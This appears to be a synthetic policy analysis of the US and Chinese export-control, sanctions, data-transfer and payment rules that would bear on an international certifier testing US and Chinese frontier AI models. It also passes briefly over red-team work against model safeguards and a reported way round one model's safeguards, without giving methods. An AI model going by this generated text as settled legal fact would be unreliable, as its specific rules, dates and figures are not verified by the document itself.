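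### What the end of the model-weights control allows

For much of 2025 and 2026, the regulations included a control specifically on AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced it in January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The new category, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it applied worldwide to such models if they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It could also cover weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology. A Chinese company might therefore have needed a US licence to send its own model from Beijing to Geneva.

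BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations, so companies were unsure of their position. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed category 4E091 on 19 November 2026.

An American developer can now send its weights to a certifier in Switzerland without a licence under that category. A Chinese developer no longer has to worry about the US claim on models it trained with American-designed chips. Published weights, including those of many DeepSeek and Alibaba models, were never in the category, and the certifier can download them.

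The EAR still covers unpublished weights after the category's removal. They would probably now be EAR99, although BIS hasn't explained how it would classify every model, and a model built for a specialised military use could fall under another control. The Entity List still applies, so the certifier couldn't pass Google's weights to Zhipu. Controls on weapons technology also still apply, and China has its own limits on sending models and data abroad. BIS could restore the category quickly, because the export control statute lets it issue rules without advance notice or public comment.

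The American clients would probably not send their weights in any case, because they could lose their lead if a copy were stolen. They can keep the model on their own servers and let testers in Geneva use it remotely. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has long held that such remote use is not an export, provided that foreign users can't download the software and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. The November rule narrows that position for computing power but leaves it largely in place for hosted software. Export controls are therefore a small obstacle to testing Google's and OpenAI's models.

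### How many chips the certifier can use for Chinese models

The same November rule made it harder to test the Chinese clients. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the chips in data centres elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to prevent this. It requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing "to or for" companies headquartered in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so Alibaba couldn't avoid it by signing through a Singapore subsidiary.

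The licence requirement begins when a data centre provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

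Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if each chip is faster. In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP for chips whose export to China it would consider case by case. About 570 chips just under that ceiling would reach the threshold.

A single test needs far fewer chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up about a terabyte of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one copy fits on two servers with eight chips each. Those sixteen chips provide about 253,000 TPP, or 2 percent of the threshold.

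But testers run many copies at once, because a thorough attack on a model's safeguards can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. If the certifier tests all four Chinese models together, with ten copies of each, it uses 640 chips and about 10.1 million TPP, which is under the limit. With twelve copies of each, it uses 768 chips and about 12.1 million TPP, which is over. A certifier with $100 million a year could afford enough chips to exceed the limit, so it would have to plan around that limit.

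The rule's phrase "to or for" could make a certifier's test count as computing for the client, though the rule was not written with certifiers in mind. The client pays for the test and wants the resulting certificate, and its model runs on the chips. The rule also covers indirect access, and BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them.

The certifier can reasonably answer that the client doesn't control what the chips do. The client can't use them to train a new model or serve customers, and it receives only a verdict and a report. A test therefore gives a Chinese company almost none of the computing power that the rule is meant to deny it. This argument is strongest when the certifier keeps the outputs. If it gave the client millions of successful attacks to use as training data, the client would gain something valuable produced by the chips. Some tests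 also retrain a copy of the model to see whether its safeguards are easy to remove, and the certifier would be wise to delete those copies.

Ordinary testing seems to fall outside the rule's purpose, but the wording may still cover it. A data centre operator facing penalties would probably follow the wording, so the certifier should assume that the rule covers its Chinese tests until BIS says otherwise.

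Other Chinese customers in the same data centre probably count towards the threshold, because it is an aggregate for the whole centre. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. If an unrelated Chinese company already rents 700 H100s in the centre, the certifier could add only about 59 before the total passed the limit, enough for three copies of one large model. BIS's explanation sometimes refers to access for "an entity", which would support measuring each customer separately, but elsewhere it refers to "companies".

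Renting in a second building might not help, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These share resources and balance work across a network as one system. Large cloud providers often run their centres this way, and the certifier can't see who their other customers are. The certifier would be safer in a small independent centre whose operator promised in the contract to keep Chinese use below the limit.

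Whoever exports or transfers the chips must get the licence, so a certifier that only rents them would not normally have to apply for one. It would have to apply if it owned the chips and began using them for Chinese clients above the threshold, because the rule covers later changes of use. Data centres already over the threshold when the rule appeared have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

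BIS will consider applications case by case, which is better than a presumption of refusal. Its January 2026 rule shows what it wants from a tester. The rule requires an independent laboratory to check certain chips before a company can sell them to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the testing must take place in the United States, the laboratory must satisfy conflict-of-interest rules, and no Chinese-headquartered entity may control it. A shared certifier might be able to show that no Chinese client controls it, but it would lose much of its claim to be international if it did all its testing in the United States.

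Using an American data centre for the Chinese models would probably avoid the November rule, because selling chips within the United States is not an export. But Chinese developers might then refuse to hand over unpublished weights, because an American court or agency could demand them from the operator. Singapore is an obvious neutral host for a US-Chinese body, but the November rule added it to the places where advanced chips need a licence. The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, but not Switzerland. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement if they meet reporting conditions, but an international certifier in Singapore could not use that exemption.

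The certifier's founders could ask for an explicit exemption for safety testing. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up computing power important subjects to comment on. The founders should also approach the Treasury, which wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent expects to exchange testing methods with China, so he would have a reason to support a narrow exemption, though nothing suggests that he has considered one.

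### If listings extend to majority-owned companies

A rule that is now suspended could suddenly extend the Entity List's restrictions to more companies. BIS used to treat a listed company's subsidiary as a separate business, which could receive American items unless it was listed too. In September 2025, BIS issued what is often called the affiliates rule, which places an organisation under the same restrictions as its owners if one or more listed companies own at least 50 percent of it. Ward and colleagues note that the rule also covers companies majority-owned by organisations on BIS's list of military end users or by some of those on the SDN List.

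The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule in November 2025 for one year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, when the trade truce between Trump and Xi is also due to end. If the two governments extend the truce, BIS may well extend the suspension again, but the notice does not commit it to doing so.

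In the worked example, the rule's immediate effect would be on Zhipu's subsidiaries. An unlisted subsidiary can currently receive an American test manual in its own right, although it can't pass the manual on to Zhipu. Once the rule applies, a majority-owned subsidiary would need a licence just as Zhipu does. The standards exception would still cover both, because material that qualifies is outside the EAR whoever receives it.

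If the clients owned the certifier, the restrictions on listed companies could apply to it too. As under OFAC's rule, the threshold is 50 percent combined ownership by listed companies, so with eight equal shareholders the certifier would reach it only if all four Chinese clients were listed. Google would then need a licence to send the certifier even routine unpublished documents, unless the standards exception covered them.

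Smaller stakes don't trigger the rule, but BIS regards a large minority stake held by a company on a US export restriction list as a warning sign. If Alibaba were on such a list, its stake in Moonshot would oblige an American supplier to check more carefully that nothing it sent to Moonshot was passed on to Alibaba. The certifier would need to know who owns each client, and it should have these ownership records ready before 10 January.

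## Checking what Chinese law allows

Chinese law allows the four Chinese developers to pay the certifier without an official's permission. Sending it their models could be harder. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on its most advanced AI models, and developers must already register some transfers. The certifier would also face conflicting laws if the US put a Chinese client on the SDN List, because China can penalise a body that drops a Chinese company to comply with US sanctions.

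### How the fee leaves China

China restricts cross-border investment much more than cross-border payments for trade and services. Under Article 5 of its 2008 Foreign Exchange Regulations, the state does not restrict ordinary international payments. Article 12 requires every payment to be based on a genuine and lawful transaction and makes the bank responsible for checking this.

Suppose Alibaba owes the certifier $12.5 million. It first files the contract with its local tax office, as it must for most service payments above $50,000. The tax office records the filing but doesn't approve or refuse the payment. If Alibaba pays in instalments, it files only before the first one. It then shows its bank the contract, the invoice and the filing. The bank checks that they match, exchanges yuan for Swiss francs if Alibaba has no foreign currency of its own, and sends the money to Geneva.

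Alibaba would probably also have to withhold value-added tax (VAT) at 6 percent, because it would use the service in China. If the contract sets a price of $12.5 million before tax, Alibaba pays the tax office another $750,000, which it can normally deduct from the VAT on its own sales. If the price includes tax, about $710,000 of each fee goes to the tax office, and the certifier loses about $2.8 million across its four Chinese clients. Income tax is a smaller concern, because China generally doesn't tax foreign bodies on income from services they perform abroad. But the tax office might treat a charge for using the certifier's mark as a royalty, which it can tax at up to 10 percent. It would be simpler to charge for the testing and let clients use the mark for free.

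No rule gives officials a general power to refuse a genuine payment for services. The bank can refuse a payment if the documents look false or the price makes no sense, so it would help if the certifier published its fees. The government can impose emergency controls in a serious balance-of-payments crisis, and it can forbid payments to a body on one of its own sanctions lists. Officials can also discourage a payment informally.

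A Chinese firm faces more procedure if its payment is a gift or an investment instead of a fee. A gift to a foreign non-profit has required a notarised agreement that states how the recipient will use the money. A founding stake in the certifier would count as outbound investment. The State Council, China's cabinet, published new rules on such investment on 1 June 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *2026年中国反制裁制度最新进展* (2026), a survey of China's recent countersanctions rules. US investment rules also make a jointly owned certifier risky, so both countries' rules give the founders reason to charge for a service and issue no shares.

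### Whether the certifier may work in China

Article 9 of China's Regulations on Certification and Accreditation forbids anyone to carry out certification in China without approval from the national certification regulator. An applicant needs at least 3 million yuan in registered capital and ten full-time certification staff. A foreign certifier may open a representative office, but only to promote its services. A body that certifies without approval risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan and the confiscation of what it earned.

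The regulations apply to work done in China. Testers who query Alibaba's model over the internet from Geneva, and issue the certificate in Geneva, have a good argument that they are working outside the country. That argument fails if they spend a week in Hangzhou inspecting how Alibaba monitors its models. Nguyen and colleagues want certifiers to examine processes like this, so remote testing alone might not be enough. Large European certification companies set up Chinese subsidiaries that obtain approval. The certifier could do the same, or hire an approved Chinese body to make the visits.

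A Swiss association or foundation would also have to consider China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations, in force since 1 January 2017. To operate in China, it must either register a representative office with the police, sponsored by a Chinese government body, or work with a Chinese partner to file each temporary activity. Article 5 forbids profit-making activity, and Article 21 forbids raising donations in China. Article 28 forbids recruiting members there unless the State Council has made an exception.

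These provisions fit a charity better than a body that sells certificates. Chinese companies belong to foreign non-profits, such as the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, so the law evidently doesn't stop them from joining abroad. The certifier could sign up its Chinese clients in Geneva and do any work in China through an ordinary company approved to certify. That company would be fully subject to Chinese law, including the countersanctions rules.

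### What a Chinese developer may hand over

Most documents a certifier needs, such as a description of a model's safeguards, contain no personal information and could leave China without a special procedure. Records of real incidents are harder to send because they may include conversations with users. Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024, a company can generally send ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year abroad without a filing. Above that number it needs a standard contract or a certification, and above one million it needs a government security assessment. Sensitive information, such as medical details, has stricter limits. The developer could avoid most of these requirements by removing names and other identifying details before sending the records.

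"Important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy, always needs a security assessment. Under the 2024 rules, a company doesn't have to treat data as important unless the authorities have told it to or have published a description that covers the data. That gives developers some certainty, but officials could still later designate a model's training data as important.

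Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without Chinese approval. A private certifier is neither, so DeepSeek could answer its questions. That would change if a US agency used the certifier to gather evidence. Once a file is lawfully in Geneva, it is arguably no longer "stored" in China, but Chinese officials could still regard the certifier as a way around the law. The certifier's contracts should state that it doesn't collect information for any government.

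The certifier should also be careful about what it asks. The State Council's supply-chain regulations allow officials to act against anyone who unlawfully gathers supply-chain information in China. They took effect on 31 March 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *China introduces new State Council decrees on supply chain security*. The certifier has good reasons to ask how much computing power a developer used, but it has less need to ask where the developer bought its chips, which is information the US government wants.

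China's rules on software vulnerabilities, also in force since 1 September 2021, would affect how the certifier's findings are shared. A company that learns of a security flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also restrict sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. They apply to flaws in "network products". An ordinary bug in the software that runs a model could count, but it is unclear whether a phrase that defeats the model's safeguards would.

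Suppose the certifier finds an attack that works on both Moonshot's and Google's models. If it tells Moonshot and the rules apply, the Chinese ministry learns of the attack two days later, possibly before Google has fixed its own model. The certifier could tell both companies at once and withhold the technical details until both have had time to respond. But it couldn't promise Google that a report to a Chinese client would stay confidential.

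China still has no general AI law that would settle these questions. Its amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks and supervising AI safety but doesn't deal with foreign testers.

### The proposed export controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. Technologies in the catalogue are either prohibited from export or restricted, which means exporting them requires a licence. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the restricted technologies could include models with certain world-leading capabilities or with at least 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The core technology of models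 trained on sensitive national data would be prohibited from export.

The comment period ended on 15 November, and no public report shows that the ministries had adopted the final catalogue by early December. But exporters have had to register since the day of the announcement. According to the notice, in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), anyone exporting a listed technology must first tell MOFCOM who will receive it, what it is for and how much the export is worth. This applies to licensing a technology for use abroad, which would probably include sending a model's unpublished weights to Geneva for testing. It also applies to exports that had begun but not finished.

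The permission a developer would need under the final catalogue depends on how the certifier gets access to the model. In answers published in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a MOFCOM spokesperson said that installing a restricted model abroad is an export, but letting foreigners use it through an application programming interface (API) is not. A developer could therefore keep a restricted model on its own servers and let a tester send it questions through an API without a licence. The spokesperson gave that answer only for restricted models, so a developer with a prohibited one should ask before assuming the same.

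API access is unsuitable for the most sensitive tests because it would show the developer the certifier's secret questions, which US export controls may forbid. If the certifier runs the model on its own computers instead, the developer has to export the weights, which may require a licence under Chinese controls. Published weights avoid this requirement because the Chinese proposal exempts technology that is already public. A large unpublished model would need permission from at least one government for these tests.

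A Chinese licence could also take too long. Under the existing technology export regulations, the authorities have up to 30 working days to decide whether to allow an export and, once the parties have signed a contract, up to 15 more to issue the licence. Together, these steps could take nine weeks. A developer that submitted its model 30 days before release, as Hassabis proposes for American testing, might release it before the certifier received the weights.

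The proposal includes quicker automatic licences for some purposes, including helping to write international standards and installing a model in the developer's own cloud abroad. The spokesperson did not name testing a model against a finished standard as one of these purposes, whereas the US exception for standards work explicitly covers conformity assessment. Alibaba could put its model in one of its foreign data centres and let the certifier test it there, but Alibaba might then be able to see the test questions. The certifier's founders could ask MOFCOM for an automatic licence that covers testing in a sealed facility. They could reasonably argue that this is safer for China than a commercial installation abroad, because the certifier would delete the weights when it finished.

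The proposal would also affect the tools that developers use to test their own models. AI technology for generating malicious code is in the prohibited class, and AI-assisted vulnerability discovery is in the restricted one. If DeepSeek built an automated attack tool to test its model's cyber abilities, the company might not be able to share it with the certifier.

### The dispute over inspecting Chinese auditors

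China has already had a long dispute over letting an outside body examine its companies' records. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is an American non-profit that Congress created in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States. For more than a decade, China refused to let it inspect audit firms there, arguing that audit files could contain state secrets and that foreign regulators had no authority in the country. Article 177 of China's Securities Law, in force since March 2020, bars foreign securities regulators from gathering evidence directly in China. It also bars anyone from sending documents about securities business out of the country without official consent.

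Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which banned US trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. In December 2021 the board formally found that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which put well over a hundred companies, including Alibaba, at risk of a trading ban.

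The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022 that let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete files and interview the auditors. Chinese regulators would supply the files and assist with the interviews. More than thirty American inspectors then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong. On 15 December 2022 the board withdrew its finding, and China revised its confidentiality rules the following year to make such inspections easier. Alibaba's shares still trade in New York. If China obstructs the board again, the board can make a new finding, and the two-year count would start from that finding.

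A voluntary certifier would be less threatening than the board, which can fine auditors and answers to a US regulator. But China gave way only when its companies stood to lose access to American investors. A certifier could not threaten anything comparable, so it would have to offer something Beijing wanted, such as easier foreign sales for Chinese models. The details of the settlement are still a useful model. Inspectors saw full records because the two governments had agreed in writing who would hand them over. The inspectors viewed them in Hong Kong, not at the auditors' mainland offices. A certifier could seek similar terms for a Chinese developer's most sensitive documents.

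### Why obeying US sanctions can break Chinese law

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国反外国制裁法*, 2021) took effect on 10 June 2021. Article 12 bans anyone, inside or outside China, from carrying out or helping to carry out foreign "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations. A Chinese company harmed by a breach can sue for damages in a Chinese court. Articles 4 and 6 let officials put those who take part in such measures, even indirectly, on a countermeasures list. Officials can then freeze a listed body's property in China and stop anyone there from dealing with it.

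MOFCOM's 2021 blocking rule, *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法*, lets the ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws, including sanctions, that improperly stop a Chinese company from doing normal business with someone in a third country. US sanctions that cut Moonshot off from a Swiss certifier would fit this description well. Article 5 would require Moonshot to report the sanctions to MOFCOM within 30 days, and the ministry could then forbid compliance.

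China added to these rules in 2025. Article 7 of the March regulations implementing the sanctions law, *实施《中华人民共和国反外国制裁法》的规定*, specifies that officials can freeze bank deposits and unpaid invoices. Separate rules on intellectual property disputes (Chinese government, 2025) took effect on 1 May and forbid anyone from carrying out foreign restrictions imposed on the pretext of such a dispute. The US government's complaint against Moonshot concerns the alleged copying of an American model, so the intellectual property rules could apply directly.

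Another decree, no. 835, took effect on 13 April 2026 and covers more than sanctions. It lets the government declare that another country has improperly applied its law outside its borders, after which nobody may help apply that law. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* describes a new Malicious Entity List for foreign bodies that promote or take part in such measures. Listed bodies can lose their visas, their assets in China and their right to receive data from China. Officials can also extend the penalties to any organisation that a listed body helps set up or run.

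This last provision is much broader than the American ownership rules, which start at 50 percent. If China listed Google, and Google had a seat on the certifier's board, Beijing could penalise the certifier without accusing it of anything. The certifier also couldn't count on an exemption. Article 6 of the decree (Xinhua, *中华人民共和国反外国不当域外管辖条例*, 2026) says Chinese citizens and organisations may ask for permission to comply with a foreign measure, but it gives foreigners no such right. A Chinese subsidiary could apply, but it would have more assets within Beijing's reach if the application failed.

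MOFCOM did not use its blocking rule for five years. Its first order, issued on 2 May 2026, forbids compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners that Washington accuses of buying Iranian oil. Later that month Beijing used the April decree for the first time, barring everyone in China from helping a European Union investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. The EU had asked for information held in China and had not yet penalised the company. Morrison Foerster concludes that Chinese regulators have so far concentrated on major international disputes and on sensitive fields such as AI.

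MOFCOM's recent language suggests that it could apply the 2021 law to AI companies. On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security barred federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products. The next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), MOFCOM called the ban a "discriminatory restrictive" measure, which is the law's wording. It also condemned the sanctions over Google's trade secrets. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026) reported that MOFCOM protested again and reserved the right to respond when Washington sanctioned two more Chinese companies in November, over Cuba. No public report shows that MOFCOM had issued a blocking order over any of these measures by early December.

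### What a Chinese listing did to TechInsights

TechInsights, a Canadian company, takes chips apart and reports on how they are built. It helped show that Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip contained parts made by Taiwan's TSMC despite US sanctions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*. On 9 October 2025, China put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List.

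That list, which dates from 2020, punishes foreign bodies that endanger China's security or treat its companies unfairly. Article 2 of the rules behind it, *不可靠实体清单规定*, covers foreign bodies that breach market principles by cutting off normal business with a Chinese company. Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reports that people and organisations in China may no longer do business with TechInsights, including sending it data or sensitive information. The company also cannot trade with China or make new investments there. The listing covers nine subsidiaries, and *China*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures, showed no end date as of May 2026.

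MOFCOM accused TechInsights and other newly listed companies of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. It didn't mention the Huawei findings specifically, so the reason for the listing is partly inferred. Unlike TechInsights, a certifier would have developers' consent to examine their models, and it wouldn't cooperate with any military. But like TechInsights, it would publish technical judgements that foreign governments could use. If it refused Zhipu a certificate and Washington cited the refusal in a new restriction, Beijing might accuse the certifier of helping to suppress a Chinese company.

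The ban on sending data would hurt a certifier as much as the ban on payments, because the certifier couldn't finish its Chinese tests even if clients had paid in advance. It could still download published Chinese models, but it would have to test them without their developers' cooperation.

### If Washington sanctioned Moonshot

In the earlier case, OFAC puts Moonshot on the SDN List halfway through its payments. The certifier suspends the test, leaving Moonshot with no certificate after spending $12.5 million, half of which is frozen in an American bank. Moonshot reports the matter to MOFCOM and sues the certifier in a Chinese court under Article 12, asking for its money back and compensation for lost sales.

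A Chinese company has already used the law in this way over a similar sum. Morrison Foerster's *私人诉权的确立以及新实施细则的出台进一步加强了中国《反外国制裁法》的执行力度* describes the case. In June 2024 OFAC put a Chinese marine engineering company on the SDN List, and a foreign customer then refused to pay the roughly $11.9 million it still owed. A court in Nanjing froze the customer's ships in China, and the engineering company sued under Article 12. The customer obtained an OFAC licence to pay security to the court, not to the sanctioned company, and the parties settled that November.

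Moonshot could also sue the bank. Haiyue, a Chinese energy company that is not itself under sanctions, sued two American banks in February and March 2026 after they froze about $40 million it was sending to a supplier in Hong Kong. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases, which were still pending in July, according to Morrison Foerster. If Haiyue wins, banks with business in China may become even more reluctant to handle a Chinese developer's fee.

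The Nanjing court had ships it could freeze, while the certifier might own nothing in China. But if DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba each still owed half their fees, a court or ministry could try to freeze that $18.75 million. Beijing could also put the certifier on one of its lists and stop the three companies from paying it.

| The certifier's choice | Fee income it gives up | Further fee income at risk each year |
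|---|---|---|
| Drop Moonshot | $12.5 million | $37.5 million from the other three Chinese clients, if Beijing penalises the certifier |
| Keep Moonshot | None | $50 million from the four American clients, if Washington sanctions the certifier |

The certifier would probably drop Moonshot, because US sanctions take effect at once, while Chinese penalties depend on a lawsuit or an official decision that may never come. This gives Beijing an incentive to penalise someone occasionally, to make the threat of Chinese penalties more credible.

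The certifier can reduce its legal risk in China beforehand. If clients pay the whole fee in advance, officials will have no unpaid invoices to freeze. The certifier's contracts could provide for suspending any client, American or Chinese, whose test it cannot lawfully or practically finish, and for arbitrating disputes in a neutral country. A Chinese court might still ignore such a clause and treat the suspension as compliance with US sanctions. The certifier should also be ready to ask OFAC for a licence like the one in the Nanjing case, so that it could at least refund Moonshot through the court. Returning $6.25 million would cost much less than losing the other three Chinese clients.

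## Judging how either government could block, order or exploit payments

Either government could stop its companies' payments to the certifier within days, even if every payment is lawful today. It could forbid the payments, privately press companies not to make them, refuse to recognise the certificate, or penalise the certifier itself. Private pressure is the most likely, because officials can apply it quickly, withdraw it quietly and leave no order for a court to review. The certifier should plan for all four clients from one country to stop paying in the same quarter.

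### Forbidding the payment or the test

Neither government would need a new law to block payments. The Treasury could put a client on the SDN List, and MOFCOM could put the certifier on one of its own lists. A government could also forbid the test instead of the payment, which would have much the same effect.

The US Commerce Department showed in June 2026 how quickly it could restrict access to AI models. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had just released. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive suspended access by any foreign national, in or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The directive did not explain the security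 concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it objected that other public models could find the same minor software flaws as Fable.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

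The restrictions lasted only 18 days, but a similar directive would bar every non-American tester in Geneva from accessing the model, even if it stayed on American servers. US export rules normally allow that arrangement.

Officials can also hesitate for months over a decision they have already made. On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to the 1260H List, which mainly restricts defence contracts, then withdrew the new list within minutes, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026). O'Keeffe (2026), in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies*, attributes the withdrawal to White House security officials' fear that dropping two Chinese memory-chip makers from the list would suggest those companies were no longer a threat. Trump was preparing to visit Beijing at the time, so the withdrawal could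 easily have looked like a favour to Xi.

The Pentagon reissued the list on 8 June, less than a month after the summit, restoring both chipmakers and keeping Alibaba. Companies had lobbied for other changes during the delay, with little success. For 115 days, a bank handling Alibaba's fee would have known that the Pentagon considered Alibaba a military company, but not whether or when it would make that official.

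A payment can also become unlawful because someone in power decides that it exploits a gap in the rules. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed November's limits on renting chips to Chinese companies for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). A certifier that structured its payments around a gap in the sanctions rules could face the same accusation.

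China's response to Meta's purchase of Manus shows that moving a business to a neutral country may not put it beyond Beijing's reach. Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026, and officials reportedly stopped two founders from leaving China during the review. In April, China's economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

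An annual fee is much less sensitive than the sale of a company, so Beijing would have less reason to forbid it. But even if Alibaba paid through a Singapore subsidiary, Beijing could stop the payment by instructing the parent company. It could also pressure the certifier's Chinese employees whenever they went home.

### Pressing companies without an order

The nearest parallel to a US block on a shared certifier involves Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which drew on a Politico report. The aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before allies received the models. Stan (2026), in *White House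 wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter justification: "Because they're American companies".

The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. At least 17 days had passed since the first report. A hold of that length would take up more than half of a 30-day pre-release testing period.

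The reversal is some evidence that the administration can accept foreign testing. But Britain is a close ally, and its institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. A certifier in Geneva with Chinese clients would find it harder to change the White House's mind. American policy on foreign access also changed four times between June and October, which would make it hard for a company to commit to a year of testing.

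Companies sometimes comply with such requests even when they disagree. In June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the usual process, but at first it released the model to only about twenty approved customers.

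An AI firm that refuses a government's request can face restrictions, as Anthropic did. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release before the June directive. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk in March after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered military contractors not to do business with Anthropic, and Trump banned its products across the government.

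Anthropic sued, with mixed results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one of the Pentagon's two designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The judge also blocked Hegseth's order and Trump's ban. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic says the March designation has lost it billions of dollars in business. A company that has watched this happen to a competitor may well give up a $12.5 million certificate if an official asks it to.

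The certifier may not be able to find out what the US government expects. An executive order in June set up a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release. The White House finalised the details in August but has not published them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration has since declined to give key documents to a non-profit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that this secrecy makes it unclear whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Companies have even less guidance on sharing models with a private foreign body.

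Opinions differ on how often officials intervene in model releases. ARI, a policy group that favours binding federal safety standards, claims in its proposal *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases". Public cases confirm that it has intervened several times in 2026, but private requests are hard to count.

China also uses informal guidance. In August 2025 officials reportedly urged Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export limits. In September the internet regulator reportedly told companies, including Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. No published law banned either purchase. Nvidia's chief executive said in October that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. In January 2026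 officials reportedly approved some purchases of a stronger chip, the H200.

Alibaba wanted those chips far more than it would want a certificate, and it had already begun testing one. If Beijing gave similar guidance about the certifier, the four Chinese clients would probably stop paying and might give commercial reasons.

### Refusing to recognise the certificate

A government can allow the payment but make the certificate useless at home. The US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has done this to Chinese-controlled test laboratories. Most electronic devices that emit radio signals need FCC approval before sale in the United States, and it accepts test results only from laboratories it recognises.

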